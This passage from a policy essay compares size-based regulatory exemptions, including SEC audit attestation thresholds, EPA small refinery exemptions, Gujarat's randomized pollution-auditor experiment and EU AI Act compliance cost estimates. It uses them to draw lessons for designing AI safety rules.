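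According to a 2022 version of the study, companies near the lines reduced their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, for example by borrowing money and paying it out to shareholders. This doesn't shrink the business, but too much debt is risky and expensive. The largest company that held itself below the $75 million line would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million. For that company, the cost of the extra debt should roughly equal the cost of the rules it escaped. Ewens and colleagues could therefore use earlier estimates of the cost of excess debt to estimate the cost of the rules.

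According to the 2024 paper, each set of rules costs companies near its threshold 1.2 to 1.8 percent of their market value, with all future costs discounted to the present. For a company worth 100 million dollars, that is 1.2 to 1.8 million dollars, or roughly 84,000 to 126,000 dollars a year at a 7 percent discount rate. All three sets together cost the median listed company 4.3 percent of its market value, or 2.1 to 6.3 percent under other assumptions.

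These are net costs, meaning everything a company dislikes about the rules, such as having to reveal information to its rivals, minus whatever it gains from complying, such as cheaper borrowing. They correspond to C − B in the decision rule, the quantity that matters for predicting whether a company will try to avoid a rule. But they leave out benefits to investors and the public, so a high net cost doesn't prove that the rule was a mistake.

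Much of the cost is fixed. The 2022 version estimates from SEC survey data that a company with ten times the float pays only about 2.9 times as much to comply with section 404, so the smaller company pays about three and a half times as much relative to its size. The common view is right on this point for listed companies, as it is for Finnish sole traders.

The size of the burden is much less certain. In 2016, Dharmapala estimated it at $4 million to $6 million for a company near the $75 million threshold, several times the figure from Ewens and colleagues. But in a later version of his work, *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, he warns that bunching alone can't establish the cost of a rule, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. He describes the bunching as relatively modest and doubts the widespread claims that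 the burden is large.

The studies also disagree about investment. Gao and colleagues found that companies near the line cut it, and Dharmapala's 2016 paper found lower investment among companies that repeatedly reported a float just below the line. Ewens and colleagues found no change. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that passing up a profitable project to avoid an audit would hurt the shareholders managers are supposed to serve. Replacing shares with debt is cheaper and easier to reverse, so I think most companies are more likely to have done that. Ewens and colleagues also found that most companies stayed just below a line for only a few years before growing past it.

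### What happened to the exempt companies' accounts

GAO compared how often exempt and nonexempt companies issued restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. From 2005 to 2011, exempt companies were generally more likely to restate. Most of the corrections made the companies' finances look worse.

The gap was probably small, though. GAO counted 4,536 companies that restated, and 2,834 of them (62 percent) were exempt. Exempt companies were also about 61 percent of all public companies in 2010. Small companies often have fewer accountants and weaker controls, so some of them would have restated more often even with an auditor's attestation.

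Restatement figures also include only the errors that somebody found. An auditor who examines a company's controls is likely to find mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, so without attestation, a company's record can look better than it is. The same problem will affect AI rules. If exempt developers report fewer dangerous capabilities than others, it may be because they ran fewer tests.

*Do Small Firms Benefit from Auditor Attestation of Internal Control Effectiveness?* avoids this problem by estimating how much revenue each company reported beyond what its business would normally produce. Such abnormal revenue is a sign that a company may be recording sales too early. It was lower, by about 1.5 percent of total assets, at companies with attestation than at exempt ones. The gap remained among companies whose managers had declared their controls effective, so managers' own assessments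 were not a good substitute for an auditor's.

Evidence from Canada supports this. Managers of listed companies there must assess their controls, but auditors don't have to check the assessments. Researchers writing in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, examined Canadian companies that had restated their accounts and were therefore likely to have had weak controls. They concluded that managers can't be relied on to report serious weaknesses without outside pressure. AI rules that rely on developers' reports about their own models may have the same problem.

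A 2019 study by McCallen and colleagues, which they summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found less benefit. Attestation raised both internal costs and audit fees at companies around the 75-million-dollar line, with little sign that it produced more informative reports on controls or more reliable accounts. The evidence that attestation improves small companies' accounts is suggestive but not settled, because the studies measure reliability in different ways and companies above and below the line differ in size.

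### Companies that choose an audit

Some exempt companies pay for attestation anyway, much as many British companies register for VAT when they don't have to. A company that wants to borrow cheaply or attract cautious investors may gain more from an auditor's approval than the attestation costs. Most of the studies GAO reviewed suggest that attestation increases investors' confidence in a company's accounts.

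Voluntary attestation works only if investors know which companies have obtained it. The SEC doesn't require exempt companies to disclose whether they obtained an attestation by choice, and GAO recommended that it consider requiring this. The SEC replied that investors could work it out from available information, but GAO still thought that investors might misread a company's status.

A similar rule for AI would cost almost nothing. A government could exempt small developers from outside testing but require them to state, in one line, whether anyone outside the company had tested their model. Developers that expect good results would then have a reason to pay for testing, and customers could judge the others for themselves. The rule would do less for an open-weight model used by hobbyists, who are less likely than a bank's investors to ask about outside checks.

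### A cheaper audit

Section 404 was unusually expensive at first, partly because the SEC gave managers no detailed instructions for complying, so they used the standard written for auditors as their guide. In 2007 the SEC issued guidance for managers, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, replaced its standard with a shorter one. Under the new standard, auditors were to concentrate on the controls where a serious error was most likely and stop testing some of the others. Companies above the exemption threshold still had the same duty, but complying took less work.

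GAO found that the costs of attestation had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes. The SEC's 2011 study also found a decline, and found that accounts were more reliable when an auditor was involved, according to an auditors' group's summary reprinted by Going Concern, an accounting news site. Auditors earn fees from this work, but GAO, which has no such interest, also found that costs had fallen.

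The guidance was only part of the reason costs fell. They would have fallen after the first year anyway, once companies had repaired their controls and auditors had learned the job. The audit fee was also only part of the cost. In the SEC's survey, companies with floats between 75 and 250 million dollars reported a median cost of about 510,000 dollars for all of section 404, including 150,000 in audit fees for attestation. Much of the rest went on work inside the company, some of which, such as the managers' assessment, exempt companies must also do.

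The timing of the bunching supports the view that costs fell. A later version of Dharmapala's paper found that bunching was concentrated between 2003 and 2009 and virtually absent from 2010 to 2015. The exemption became permanent in 2010, which should have given companies more reason to stay below the line, but they stopped trying, apparently because crossing it no longer mattered much. Another possible reason is that, from December 2005, the SEC let companies regain the exemption in the first year their float fell below 50 million dollars, which made crossing the line easier to reverse.

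Raising the threshold for a duty only moves the point below which companies bunch, as happened with British VAT. Making the duty cheaper weakens every company's reason to stay below the threshold and keeps the check on companies' accounts. Finland's simpler VAT reports had a similar effect. But the audit and the Finnish reports were both much more complicated than they needed to be, and a simple duty leaves less to cut. Europe's six-page training-data template, for example, has little left to remove except the information itself.

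### Banks and fund advisers

Banks provide another check on whether fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. In 2016, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated from a survey of community banks that compliance made up nearly 9 percent of non-interest running costs at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and about 3 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks reported these figures themselves, but even if they all overstated their compliance costs by the same proportion, the smallest banks' share would still be about three times as large.

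American banks also face a threshold at 10 billion dollars in assets. Above it, the federal consumer protection agency examines them directly, and the fees they can charge shops for debit card payments are capped. A bank that stays at 9.9 billion may be protecting its card revenue rather than avoiding paperwork, the same ambiguity that made the Finnish VAT threshold hard to interpret. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, who developed the bunching method that Ewens and colleagues used, studied how banks clustered below the Dodd-Frank Act's thresholds. The compliance costs they inferred were substantial but well below what banks had reported.

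The same thing happened with advisers to private investment funds, who must follow more SEC rules once they manage over 150 million dollars. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study of advisers who stayed just below that threshold. Advisers' pay depends largely on how much money they manage, so staying small reduces their income. The income they gave up implied an average compliance cost of 54,000 dollars a year between 2013 and 2022, which was within the range the SEC had predicted and far below most industry estimates.

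Companies asking for relief have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs. Ewens and colleagues note that when the SEC proposed faster filing deadlines, companies with floats of around $75 million gave cost estimates ranging from $12,500 to $5 million. AI developers' claims about what safety rules will cost deserve the same caution, particularly because nobody can yet check them against the behavior of thousands of firms near a threshold.

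Compliance costs sometimes weigh more on mid-sized firms than on the smallest ones. According to a study described by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, compliance costs an average American company 1.3 to 3.3 percent of its wage bill, and the share is highest at around 500 employees. One likely reason is that tiny firms are exempt from many rules, while very large ones spread the cost over more staff. Ewens and colleagues found a similar pattern after 2002, when costs jumped for companies with floats between 75 and 700 million dollars. An exemption can therefore shift the heaviest relative burden to companies just above its size limit.

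### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation, an audit of a company's internal controls, only for companies with a float of at least $2 billion. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8 percent of public companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt. These companies account for only 6.5 percent of the total float, so almost all investors' money would still be in companies whose controls are audited.

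The argument for a size threshold is good in finance, because a company's shareholders bear most of the loss when its accounts are false, and small companies have less of other people's money to lose. It is weaker for AI, because a small developer's model could harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

The proposal is part of a plan by the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to persuade more companies to list their shares. Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* reports his slogan, "Make IPOs Great Again". The number of listed companies has fallen from over 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000. But Ewens and colleagues estimate that regulatory costs explain only about 7.3 percent of the decline in new listings, according to Columbia Business School. Companies can now raise large sums from private investors, so they have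 less need to list, whatever the rules cost.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress meant some of the earlier exemptions as a temporary on-ramp for new companies, and that the SEC would make them the norm for public companies. He also doubts that the SEC has the authority to do this. The 2010 law exempts any company outside two categories that the SEC defines, so the agency could redefine them and free thousands of companies from a duty that Congress imposed. Lawmakers who let a regulator adjust the thresholds in an AI law face the same risk.

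By the end of October, opponents were still urging the SEC to withdraw the proposal. Umesh (2026), citing the *Financial Times* in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees if it is adopted. The firms' claims about the value of audits therefore need as much checking as companies' claims about the cost.

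## Environment: exempt refineries in the United States, publicly paid auditors in India

The American audit exemption frees small companies automatically, but environmental regulators have tried two other approaches. In the United States, a small oil refinery can ask the government to exempt it from a fuel rule on grounds of hardship. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator stopped factories from choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and had the auditors paid with public money instead.

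### Do environmental rules weigh more on small businesses?

Pollution control involves equipment that costs nearly as much for a small factory as for a large one, so we might expect small factories to spend more for each dollar of output. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, found the opposite among American manufacturers. (This is Randy Becker of the Census Bureau, not the Becker who wrote *Crime and Punishment*.)

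The researchers used a Census Bureau survey of what plants spent each year to run their pollution controls, including wages, materials, energy, contractors and wear on equipment. They matched the answers to records of each plant's staff and output, giving 321,526 annual observations between 1974 and 2005. After allowing for differences between industries, states and years, they found that plants with at least 1,000 employees spent $1.91 to $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50. For a plant with $10 million of output, the difference is roughly $19,000 to $55,000 a year.

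The range is wide because many small plants reported spending nothing. Fifty-one percent of plants with fewer than 50 employees did, compared with 5 percent of those with 1,000 or more. The lower estimate assumes all these reports are accurate, while the higher one assumes that every plant reporting nothing had some spending the survey failed to record. Becker and colleagues think the true figure lies in between.

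Company size mattered too. The survey didn't cover every plant a company owned, so the study measured company size by whether a company had one plant or several. Plants in multi-site companies spent more than otherwise similar single-site plants, and the largest plants in these companies spent the most.

The study's results are still consistent with pollution control having fixed costs. Among plants that spent anything, some versions of the analysis found that smaller ones spent more per dollar of output. Becker and colleagues conclude that lighter rules or lighter enforcement for small plants outweighed this disadvantage. A plant may also spend little because it is breaking the law, which carries little risk when inspectors rarely visit. The survey also leaves out businesses that never opened. An earlier study by Dean and colleagues, covering 170 industries, found fewer new small businesses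 in industries with high pollution-control costs.

The opposing estimates come mainly from a series of papers for the US Small Business Administration. Crain and Crain (2010) put the cost of environmental rules per employee almost five times as high for small businesses as for large ones. Harrington had already criticized an earlier paper in the series for relying on a result based on employee numbers and ignoring an opposite result based on sales. A later estimate by Crain and Crain, quoted in *Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2023), covers all federal rules and has a much smaller gap: $11,724 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 staff and $9,083 in firms with more than 100.

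I find the plant-level evidence more convincing because it compares what individual plants reported spending. Two of its three authors worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has an interest in finding that its rules don't overburden small firms, but the Small Business Administration has the opposite interest. The data end in 2005, so they don't cover newer rules.

### A fuel rule with a hardship exemption

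In 2005 Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires American vehicle fuel to include a minimum amount of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol. Every gallon of renewable fuel comes with a tradable credit. Refineries must submit credits to EPA in proportion to the gasoline and diesel they produce. They can earn credits by blending renewable fuel themselves or buy them from companies with a surplus.

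Unlike the cost of an audit, the cost of these credits rises with output. A refinery that makes a tenth as much fuel needs a tenth as many credits. Apart from paperwork, the rule therefore costs a small refinery more per gallon only if the refinery pays more for each credit or recovers less of the cost from its customers.

Congress nevertheless exempted all small refineries until 2011 and let them apply for extensions after that on the grounds of "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase it did not define. A refinery counts as small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day over a year. The limit applies to each refinery, not to its owner, and EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) notes that large multinational companies own many of the small refineries. A company with ten refineries that each process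 70,000 barrels a day could apply for all ten, while a company with a single refinery that processes 80,000 could not apply. California's AI law avoids this problem by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own.

The exemption also favors refineries that were already in business. To apply, a refinery must have received the original exemption, which meant sending EPA a letter at the time to confirm its size. In August 2026 EPA turned away one refinery that had qualified as small in 2004 but never sent the letter, and another because it had processed more than 75,000 barrels a day in 2025. A small refinery that opens today can't apply, even if the rule causes it severe hardship.

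### How the decisions changed

Whether a refinery got an exemption has depended heavily on the year EPA decided. The table combines the counts in GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) with EPA's own counts. A partial exemption excuses a refinery from half the credits it would otherwise owe.

| Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| For fuel years 2013–2015 | At most 8 exemptions a year, for about half the applicants |
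| For fuel years 2016, 2017 and 2018 | 19, 35 and 31 exemptions, for nearly all applicants |
| April and June 2022 | EPA denies 105 petitions, covering 2016–2021 |
| July 2023 | EPA denies 26 petitions |
| August 2025 | 175 petitions: 63 full exemptions, 77 partial |
| November 2025 | 16 petitions: 2 full, 12 partial |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 petitions: 1 full, 2 partial |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 petitions: 18 full, 11 partial |

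The Department of Energy scores each petition for EPA. In 2009 it concluded that the rule caused no small refinery disproportionate hardship, since every refinery could buy credits in the same competitive market. Congress told it to study the question again and to consult the small refineries. In its second study, in 2011, the department assumed that refineries without their own blending might pay more, and found hardship at 14 of them. It scored refineries on whether the rule hit them harder than others and whether it threatened their survival.

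At first a refinery usually had to fail both tests to get an exemption. From 2015, Congress used reports accompanying its spending bills to tell the department to recommend a half exemption for a refinery that failed either test, and to tell EPA to follow the recommendation. EPA went further and granted a full exemption whenever the department recommended half. Politics also played a part. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, describes Scott Pruitt, who ran EPA early in President Trump's first term, as much more active in granting exemptions.

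President Biden's EPA reversed course in 2022 and denied exemptions. It reasoned that all refineries pay the same price for credits and recover it by charging more for fuel, so none could suffer hardship. It also withdrew 31 exemptions it had already granted for 2018, but did not make those refineries hand in the missing credits.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the 2022 denials in 2024. It held that EPA was wrong to consider only the cost of complying and not other economic factors, and that the rule didn't have to be the only cause of a refinery's hardship. The court also found that EPA had not shown that each of these refineries recovered its full costs.

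In August 2025, under President Trump again, EPA returned to the department's scores and began granting partial exemptions. It said it was reaffirming a policy from his first term (Oklahoma Farm Report, *EPA Announces Action on Small Refinery Exemptions*). That first round cleared a backlog going back to 2016. EPA granted exemptions in 14 of 16 cases that November (EPA, 2025) and in three of six the following August (EPA, 2026). Across the four rounds since the ruling, it granted 186 of 231 petitions, or about four out of five.

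The policy changed because Congress, the courts and successive administrations interpreted the same undefined phrase differently, not because the refineries became much richer or poorer. A law that excused AI developers on grounds of hardship would be open to the same pressures unless it defined how to measure hardship.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined the exemption decisions for 2013 to 2021 and found that neither EPA nor the Department of Energy had written procedures for them. It concluded that the decisions appeared ad hoc, which made it hard for refineries and renewable fuel producers to plan. The law gives EPA 90 days to decide, but in five of the nine years it took more than 200 days to decide over half of the petitions. An exemption helps a refinery less if it arrives after the refinery has had to buy credits.

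GAO also tested EPA's claim that everyone pays the same price for credits. EPA's trading records showed that small refineries had paid more on average than large ones, and GAO found that EPA had never checked the claim. EPA disagreed with one of GAO's seven recommendations and partly accepted the other six.

Higher credit prices make compliance more expensive, but they don't prove that refiners suffer hardship. Geoff Cooper of the Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, told the farming magazine Farm Progress that all refiners pass the cost on to fuel blenders. He has an interest in saying this, because his members sell less when EPA grants exemptions. But the magazine also reported that GAO didn't analyze whether the rule caused refiners hardship.

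Suppose refineries need 10 credits for every 100 gallons, and a credit costs a dollar. The rule then adds 10 cents to the cost of each gallon. Because competing refineries face the same cost, they can raise the price of fuel by about 10 cents, and drivers pay it. An exempt refinery can charge the higher price without buying credits, so it makes about 10 cents more on every gallon, whether or not it was struggling.

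EPA still believes that the national market works roughly this way, but it says it lacks the local price data to check each refinery. It now grants exemptions using the Department of Energy's test of whether the rule threatens a refinery's survival. The test assumes that the refinery recovers none of its compliance costs, and EPA acknowledges that this probably overstates the cost and so favors granting exemptions.

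Outsiders can't check the results either. E&E News' *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate* reports that EPA doesn't name the refineries it exempts or publish its reasoning for each one, because the companies claim the information is confidential. AI developers would have an equally strong case for keeping their accounts private. A public hardship test could reveal a start-up's finances to its rivals, which is itself a proprietary cost, but if the test were secret, the public couldn't tell hardship from favoritism.

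Some small refineries surely struggle. Their number fell steadily from 1947 to 2013, according to a Federal Trade Commission report that GAO cites, but most of that decline came before the fuel rule existed. Larger refineries are more efficient, and companies that own several tend to close the small ones first. An exemption may keep some small refineries open longer, but that makes it more a subsidy for a declining industry than a correction for an unfair rule.

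### Who paid for the missing fuel

The August 2026 round excused 29 refineries from 1.76 billion credits for 2025. At the assumed price of a dollar per credit, the average refinery saved about $61 million, which would easily cover lawyers to argue its case.

Who pays for an exemption depends on whether EPA makes other refineries cover the missing credits. Suppose ten equal refineries together owe 100 credits and EPA excuses one. If EPA leaves the other nine refineries' shares unchanged, they still owe 10 credits each, and the total falls to 90. Producers of renewable fuel, and the farmers who supply them, lose a tenth of the required sales. If EPA instead raises the nine refineries' shares to keep the total at 100, they owe about 11.1 credits each. They pay more, and so do drivers if the refineries raise their prices.

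Renewable fuel producers told GAO that the many exemptions of the late 2010s may have reduced demand for their fuel. The 31 exemptions for 2018 covered more than 13 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, compared with US production of 207 billion gallons that year. The producers' complaints don't show how much blending was lost, since a company may blend ethanol even if no refinery needs the credit.

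In August 2026 EPA said it would propose adding the entire unexpected part of the 2025 shortfall to the requirements for 2026 and 2027, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Announces Action on 2025 Small Refinery Exemptions and Related Actions* (2026). Biofuels Digest's *EPA grants dozens of SREs to dismay of biofuels industry* (2026) reports that renewable fuel producers were still unhappy. American Ag Network's *EPA Issues Additional Decisions on Small Refinery Exemptions* reports that trade groups for soybean growers and processors had asked for full reallocation. Under EPA's plan, the cost of the exemptions would fall mainly on the refineries that don't get one.

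Regulators couldn't shift an AI developer's safety duty to another company in this way. A gallon of ethanol does the same job whichever refinery pays for it, so EPA can make up for an exemption by requiring more from other refineries. But if an AI developer skips a safety test, extra tests of Google's own models won't show whether that developer's model is dangerous. The exemption would therefore leave the public at greater risk.

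### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories

Gujarat has some of India's most polluted rivers and industrial areas. Since 1996 its High Court has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Until the experiment, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

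Everyone involved told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of most textile plants would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. These were small and medium-sized plants with less than about 2 million dollars of capital investment, and most of them made textiles. For two years, the chosen half had a new system with four parts:

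- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

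The researchers raised the money, so a government that copied the system would need its own source of funding, such as a tax or a fee that every factory pays into a common pool.

### False readings just under the limit

To check the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat some measurements at factories that still hired their own auditors. The clearest discrepancy was in small particles in boiler smoke, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants complied, but the engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit.

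The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously close to the limit. They put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent there. Unlike firms that keep themselves just below a tax threshold, the factories had not held down their pollution to get there. The auditors had made up many of the figures, and a result just inside the limit would attract less attention than a perfect one. They even gave some very clean plants a figure near the limit, perhaps because inventing a passing number cost less than measuring the real one.

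Across all the air and water pollutants in the study, the engineers found 56 percent of readings within the limits. The auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' checks. Some audit firms worked in both groups of factories during the same season, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new system. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, since differences in skill or wealth between firms can't explain a difference within one firm.

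Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the chosen half got all of them. They did see reported pollution jump at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an unsupervised auditor could simply keep the extra money.

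An AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside evaluator has the same influence over the result as the Gujarat factories had. Random checks are harder to arrange for AI because testers need access to the same version of the model and may need weeks to repeat the work. But a regulator could have a second team repeat a small sample of the tests, just as the Gujarat system rechecked only one reading in five.

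### What the factories did

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest but worthwhile reduction. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, and air pollution hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

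The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement. They improved most because the regulator mainly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. In terms of the decision rule, honest audits raised every plant's chance of getting caught, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty large enough to change their behavior.

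The experiment also tested a compliance subsidy, because factories under the new system got their audits free. This did not noticeably raise the share that submitted reports, even though these were fairly small businesses. If cost had been stopping them, the share should have risen. In the first year, 70 percent of the factories with free audits submitted a report, against 74 percent of those that still paid. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 percent. Both differences could be due to chance. Some of the factories that didn't submit had closed, changed products or disputed that the rule covered them, and others chose to take the risk.

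The researchers estimate that the new system cost about 1,300 dollars per factory, including auditors' work and new pollution equipment, and that cleaner air and water brought benefits of about 7,300 dollars. They call these figures tentative because the cost leaves out running the equipment and the value of less pollution is hard to estimate. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors too.

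### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

The regulator also sends its own inspectors, and during the same period the researchers tested whether more visits would improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more.

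Random visits probably had little effect because they often reached plants without serious violations. When the regulator's own inspectors chose where to go, they found more of the extreme violators. They concentrated so heavily on suspected polluters that half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment's data to model these choices, and in their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the experiment directly measured the weak effect of the random visits.

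Discretion worked well in Gujarat, where inspectors used it to look for serious violators and the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for the same plants. It worked badly in EPA's refinery decisions. EPA was deciding who deserved relief from a costly duty, so every refinery and fuel producer had a reason to lobby it. Random selection was useful in the Gujarat audits because it kept auditors from choosing their clients and from knowing which readings someone would check.

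The inspection results suggest that the EU's thinly staffed AI Office should look hardest at the developers it suspects most. That requires good information about which developers to suspect. The Indian regulator had poor information even though it visited plants and measured their smoke, and the 2018 study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Free technical help

Governments can also pay for advice. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act require every state to run a program that helps small businesses understand and follow air pollution rules. The programs mainly serve firms with 100 or fewer employees that aren't major polluters. A dry cleaner, for example, can ask which permits it needs and how to reduce its fumes. Each state also has an ombudsman who represents small businesses in dealings with regulators.

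The evidence that these programs reduce pollution is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Businesses choose whether to ask for help, and those that ask are probably more motivated to comply, so a simple comparison with those that don't would make the help look more effective than it is. Programs can easily count the businesses they have advised, but those counts don't measure emissions.

Information improved compliance in the Danish farm studies, which gives some reason for optimism, but the results from Gujarat are a reason for caution. Auditors there had to recommend ways to control pollution under both systems, and the factories that improved were mainly those at risk of severe penalties. If better advice had caused the improvement, we would expect moderately dirty factories to have improved too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an auditor who never measured a factory's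 pollution probably gave it poor advice.

The effect of advice also depends on why small polluters spend so little. Half of the smallest American plants in the study by Becker and colleagues reported no spending on pollution control. Advice could help owners who don't know the rules, but it would do little to change those who ignore the rules because inspectors seldom visit. A state could test this by offering advice to a random half of its small polluters and then measuring emissions from all of them, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

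## Europe's relief for smaller AI companies, and cheaper ways to comply

Europe's AI Act gives smaller companies advice, supervised testing and lighter duties. In July 2026 the EU also postponed some of the Act's most demanding rules for companies of every size. Most of this relief concerns high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software. Makers of these systems must test and document them, make sure people can oversee them, and run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting products. Lobbyists and politicians have argued that small companies can't afford this, and their best-known figures come from one study.

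### Where the 17 percent came from

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create for one AI system, estimated how long each would take, and priced the time at 32 euros an hour. The European Commission paid for the study, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led it together with two consultancies.

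| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

About 343 hours of work account for 10,977 euros of the 29,277-euro total. The rest is a fifth of an employee's annual salary (12,800 euros), security testing (5,000) and extra data (500). The total is 17.2 percent of the 170,000 euros that Renda and colleagues assumed the system itself costs to develop.

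The 17 percent applies only to a company that does none of this work already. Most companies check that their software is accurate whether or not a law requires it. After allowing for such habits and for learning over time, the study cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36 percent, to roughly 18,700 euros, or 11 percent. But most experts at one of the study's workshops thought 32 euros an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling all wages would raise the original total to about 53,000 euros, or 31 percent.

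The percentage also depends on the system's price. If the work were the same, it would cost 59 percent of the price of a 50,000-euro system and 3 percent of the price of a million-euro system.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, estimated that the Act would cost European businesses 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025 and 31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the study's researchers, replied that the center seemed to have applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, while the study had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The researchers' own estimate for the EU in 2025 was 726 million euros, a fifteenth of the center's figure, or about 1.5 billion with certification. The center had also treated whole sectors such as education as high-risk, although the draft law covered only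 particular uses within them, such as software that assesses students.

### The 400,000-euro figure

The other well-known number is the cost of a quality management system. Renda and colleagues got most of their figures for it from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that launches a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought his estimates were the most realistic.

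If the company has no quality system, it pays 193,000 to 330,050 euros to set one up and certify its first product. Running the system costs another 71,400 euros a year, mostly the salary of one full-time employee. The first year therefore costs between 264,400 and 401,450 euros. To estimate the cost for smaller companies, the researchers split it into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff:

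first-year cost = fixed costs + variable costs × (employees ÷ 100)

They treated the whole salary, the annual audit and about half of the set-up costs as fixed. The table applies their formula to three sizes of company.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

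The ten-person company pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest one. If it had sales of 1.5 million euros and a 10 percent profit margin, its yearly profit of 150,000 euros wouldn't cover even the lower estimate. If the figures are right, the common view that small firms can't afford to comply is plausible for a company like this.

These cost estimates are probably too high for hiring or credit software. For the 100-person company, the total includes 77,000 to 114,000 euros for audits and reviews by an outside assessor. But a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, indicates that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need such an assessor. Without one, that company's costs fall by more than a quarter. A ten-person company might also manage without a full-time compliance officer.

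Companies with several products can spread the cost, since each additional product adds only 13,000 to 37,500 euros. A 100-person company with five products would pay 63,000 to 110,000 euros per product in the first year. The burden is heaviest for small companies that depend on one product, as many start-ups do.

Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of outside legal advice and the income a company loses while it waits for certification, which makes the estimate too low. Small companies are less likely to have their own lawyers, so the missing legal fees matter more to them.

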